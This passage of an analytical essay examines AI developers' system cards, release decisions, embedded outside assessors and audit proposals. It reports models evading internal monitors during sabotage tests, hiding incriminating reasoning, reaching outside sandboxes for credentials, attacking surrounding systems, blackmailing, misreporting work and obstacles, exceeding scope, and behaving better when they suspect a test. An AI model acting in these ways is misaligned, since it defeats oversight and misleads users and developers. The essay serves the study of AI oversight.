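OpenAI also made the embarrassing admission to customers that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes one of the company's own safeguards less reliable. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

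Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from November 2026 on how often models reach outside a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers test them. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

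### Bad news that helps sell the model

Some of these findings also advertise the model. A warning that a model finds too many security flaws is a strong endorsement to customers who want to find them. OpenAI based its Critical rating partly on Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known browser flaws. Two days later, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the same score among the model's achievements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

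The rating is still some evidence of candour, because OpenAI could have advertised the score without the rating and so avoided the extra safeguards.

Other embarrassing figures belong to an older model and make the new one look good. Anthropic's 39% for Mythos 5 is a bad result that makes Mythos 5.2 look better by comparison. OpenAI did something similar with a test it built after the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model very hard or impossible tasks and checks whether it attacks the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of runs in one version of the test, and Astra never did. The launch page lists 48% for Sol, perhaps because it counts a different set of runs, but either figure helps OpenAI promote Astra. OpenAI could not have given buyers the figure when it released Sol in July, because the test didn't exist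 yet.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. OpenAI's overview of Astra lists seven things that readers most need to know: four improvements over Sol, the cybersecurity rating, new monitoring, and one decline. Astra may really be better in most respects, in which case that balance is accurate. But a developer that ran 200 tests and published 150 would look candid even if it had left out the 50 least favourable results, because outsiders could not tell which ones were missing.

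The decline in monitoring is the hardest finding to explain away because it concerns the model on sale, has no obvious marketing value, and appears in the overview rather than deep in the card. OpenAI softened the finding by noting that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also gave no risk tier for loss of control, so readers got the evidence without an official conclusion.

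### Whether any finding changed a release

Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it published the blackmail result. It applied stricter safeguards than before, but because of the risk from biological weapons rather than the blackmail result. It judged that the model's troubling behaviour was not a major new risk, partly because the model showed no consistent tendency to pursue goals of its own. Apollo's warning may have had more effect, since the released version was not the one Apollo had tested. But developers keep training early versions anyway, so it is hard to say how much the warning contributed.

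Astra's cybersecurity rating clearly affected its release. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened protections. It released the model 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't work out how much of that time was delay. (The two-week pause in training that summer followed the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI would presumably have needed it whatever rating Astra received.)

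The rating also changed who could use the model and for what. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with approved defenders to follow. The general release began with businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). TechRadar criticised the company for releasing the model "anyway" in its headline on Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI promised adequate safeguards in its framework, not that it would withhold a Critical model permanently. A better question for critics is whether Astra's safeguards are adequate.

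OpenAI went further with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying on 28 September 2026 that it would not release it (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on its predecessor in some areas but fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

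This is strong evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but much weaker evidence about system cards, because a card normally accompanies a model that has passed. SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model the developer never deploys. The findings that most affect a company's decisions may therefore be the least likely to appear in a card, which makes published cards look less consequential than the testing behind them.

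The decision was also less of a commercial sacrifice for OpenAI than it might seem. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so a company would have commercial reasons to hold it back even if it didn't care about catastrophic risk. Jain described the problem as a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which is partly a question of quality. OpenAI also had other new models to sell, including GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which had come out the week before.

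Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, said that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. It also said that instructions OpenAI had added to its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. The fault sounds much like one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1. It may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. Readers would need scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to know which.

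A company may keep using a model internally after cancelling its release. Jain said OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 for its own research, the public would have no right to a report on that use.

### David Robinson's resignation

Five days after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, David Robinson announced that he had quit the company. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic.

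Robinson wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument from TechCrunch's report. In rough summary, he says OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. He argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures" because the company learns from things going wrong. He also argues that the failures grow as the models become more capable, so a method that worked well for chatbots becomes unacceptable.

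He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he thought the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) includes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

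The reply lists useful measures but doesn't really address the complaint about pace. The cancelled launch is a better response, although a company that plans a major release for the month after its last one is still moving very fast.

According to press reports, Robinson complained about haste, not false reports. That is mildly reassuring about the accuracy of the cards, since few people would know better if OpenAI had falsified them. It is less reassuring about their influence, because the person in charge of writing down the risks evidently didn't think that doing so made the company careful enough. Sociologists who study decoupling would expect this kind of gap between formal reporting and practice.

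The nuclear comparison has a weakness, because nuclear engineers' procedures depend on knowing how a reactor fails. Robinson wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." But David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who wants AI development to pause, told Al Jazeera that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely. If Krueger is right, nuclear engineers don't know how to build AI safely either. Robinson could reply that backups and slow planning help even when a machine is only partly understood, and perhaps help most then.

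### Assessors inside the companies

Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, said the cancellation of GPT-6.1 was a reminder that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders watch more closely.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). The table compares these arrangements with METR's earlier test of Claude Opus 5.5.

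| | METR's test of Opus 5.5 | METR inside Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Access | Ten business days, five tasks | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Company's power over the text | Could edit the summary | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information |
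| Company's power over publication | Printed the summary in its own card | No veto | Can request a delay; the assessors publish independently |

The greatest benefit of such access is that it makes selective reporting harder. If a company ran 200 tests and published 150, an assessor who can see internal results can notice the gap and ask about the other 50. Assessors can also examine models that a company uses in-house or decides not to release, which may never appear in a system card.

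OpenAI's right to redact looks broader than Anthropic's, because a company can call almost anything confidential. How much this matters depends largely on whether readers can see where text has been redacted. Delaying a report can also do harm, even if its text doesn't change. If OpenAI asked for a three-week delay and the assessor agreed, a report that was ready before a launch might come out after it, and readers would have to wait, as they did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

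Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but METR's position is weaker. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there and work for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and the company still decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

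Relying on so few organisations is another weakness. METR now works inside both companies, and it introduced the idea of safety frameworks and wrote a template for them. There is no suggestion that it has been lenient, but if it overlooks a problem, both companies' reviews may miss it.

### What even a good test cannot establish

Like the companies, outside assessors mostly give a model tasks and watch how it behaves. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this kind of evidence suits some claims but not others. A model that completes a difficult break-in during a test has that ability. But if a model never lies during a test, the results can't show whether it is honest or recognised the test and behaved well until it was over.

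They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true.

Unfavourable findings are stronger evidence than favourable ones. Astra's Critical rating rests on things the model did, while its perfect record on the Hugging Face test shows only that it didn't misbehave under those conditions. Anthropic's 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 has the same limitation. Help Net Security reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The fall from 39% is probably mostly real, but some of it could be due to the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

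Seth and Sankarapu also want assessors to examine the model's internals. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those results are impressive, but they aren't good enough when deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 responses would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

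The experiment also needed access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside assessors did not routinely have when the paper came out in May. Employee-like access could change that, and OpenAI's choice of Goodfire suggests it expects some work of this kind. But Seth and Sankarapu don't think the science is mature enough to settle the matter on its own.

### Auditing against a weak standard

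Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would turn this sort of access into a profession. An auditor, in their proposal, would verify a company's safety claims using non-public information and then judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including its in-house models, its information security and the way it makes safety decisions. They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

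- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- **Level 2** involves more access to private information and a view of risk across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't yet feasible. At the top level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

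METR's position inside Anthropic looks like a step towards the second level, though a few months' work will show more than the announcement does.

To guard against the usual failings of auditors, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. Each audit conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees auditors of public companies, to keep audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise".

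Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, contributed to the paper. These organisations would benefit from greater demand for auditors, but many of the rules proposed in the paper would constrain them. According to the paper, contributing to it doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

Gallagher's more basic objection is that an audit is only as good as the standard behind it. For example, Anthropic could pass an audit of its compliance framework without anyone learning whether its security was any good. A certificate might even make things worse, because readers would trust it more than the company's own word.

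Brundage and colleagues propose auditors who would apply regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policy, and who could choose their own measures of success. This only partly solves the problem of companies setting the standard they are judged by. California's law and industry best practice both rest largely on what the companies themselves write and do, so the standard would still come indirectly from them.

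Gallagher would prefer an outside body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. For AI, Gallagher points to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods. Competition could encourage better methods, but it could also reward the bodies that were most lenient with their clients, so the government would have to police the licences. The federal government has shown little interest in such a system. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 called for overriding state AI laws without requiring independent verification in their place.

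Accounting also shows that good standards aren't enough. The standards board had been writing rules for almost thirty years when Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress created the board that oversees auditors only after that. More fundamentally, the analogy is limited because many accounting questions, such as how to record a lease, have no answer until a standards board sets a convention. Whether a model is hiding its goals is a question of fact, so a committee that picks the wrong test will get the wrong answer even if everyone applies it fairly.

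The objection is much weaker against the first half of an audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company has told the truth, because that needs no agreed standard of safety. An auditor could confirm when a company ran its tests, how many attempts it allowed and whether it left any results out. An auditor with access to Google's test records in April 2025 could have said whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for severe risks before releasing it.
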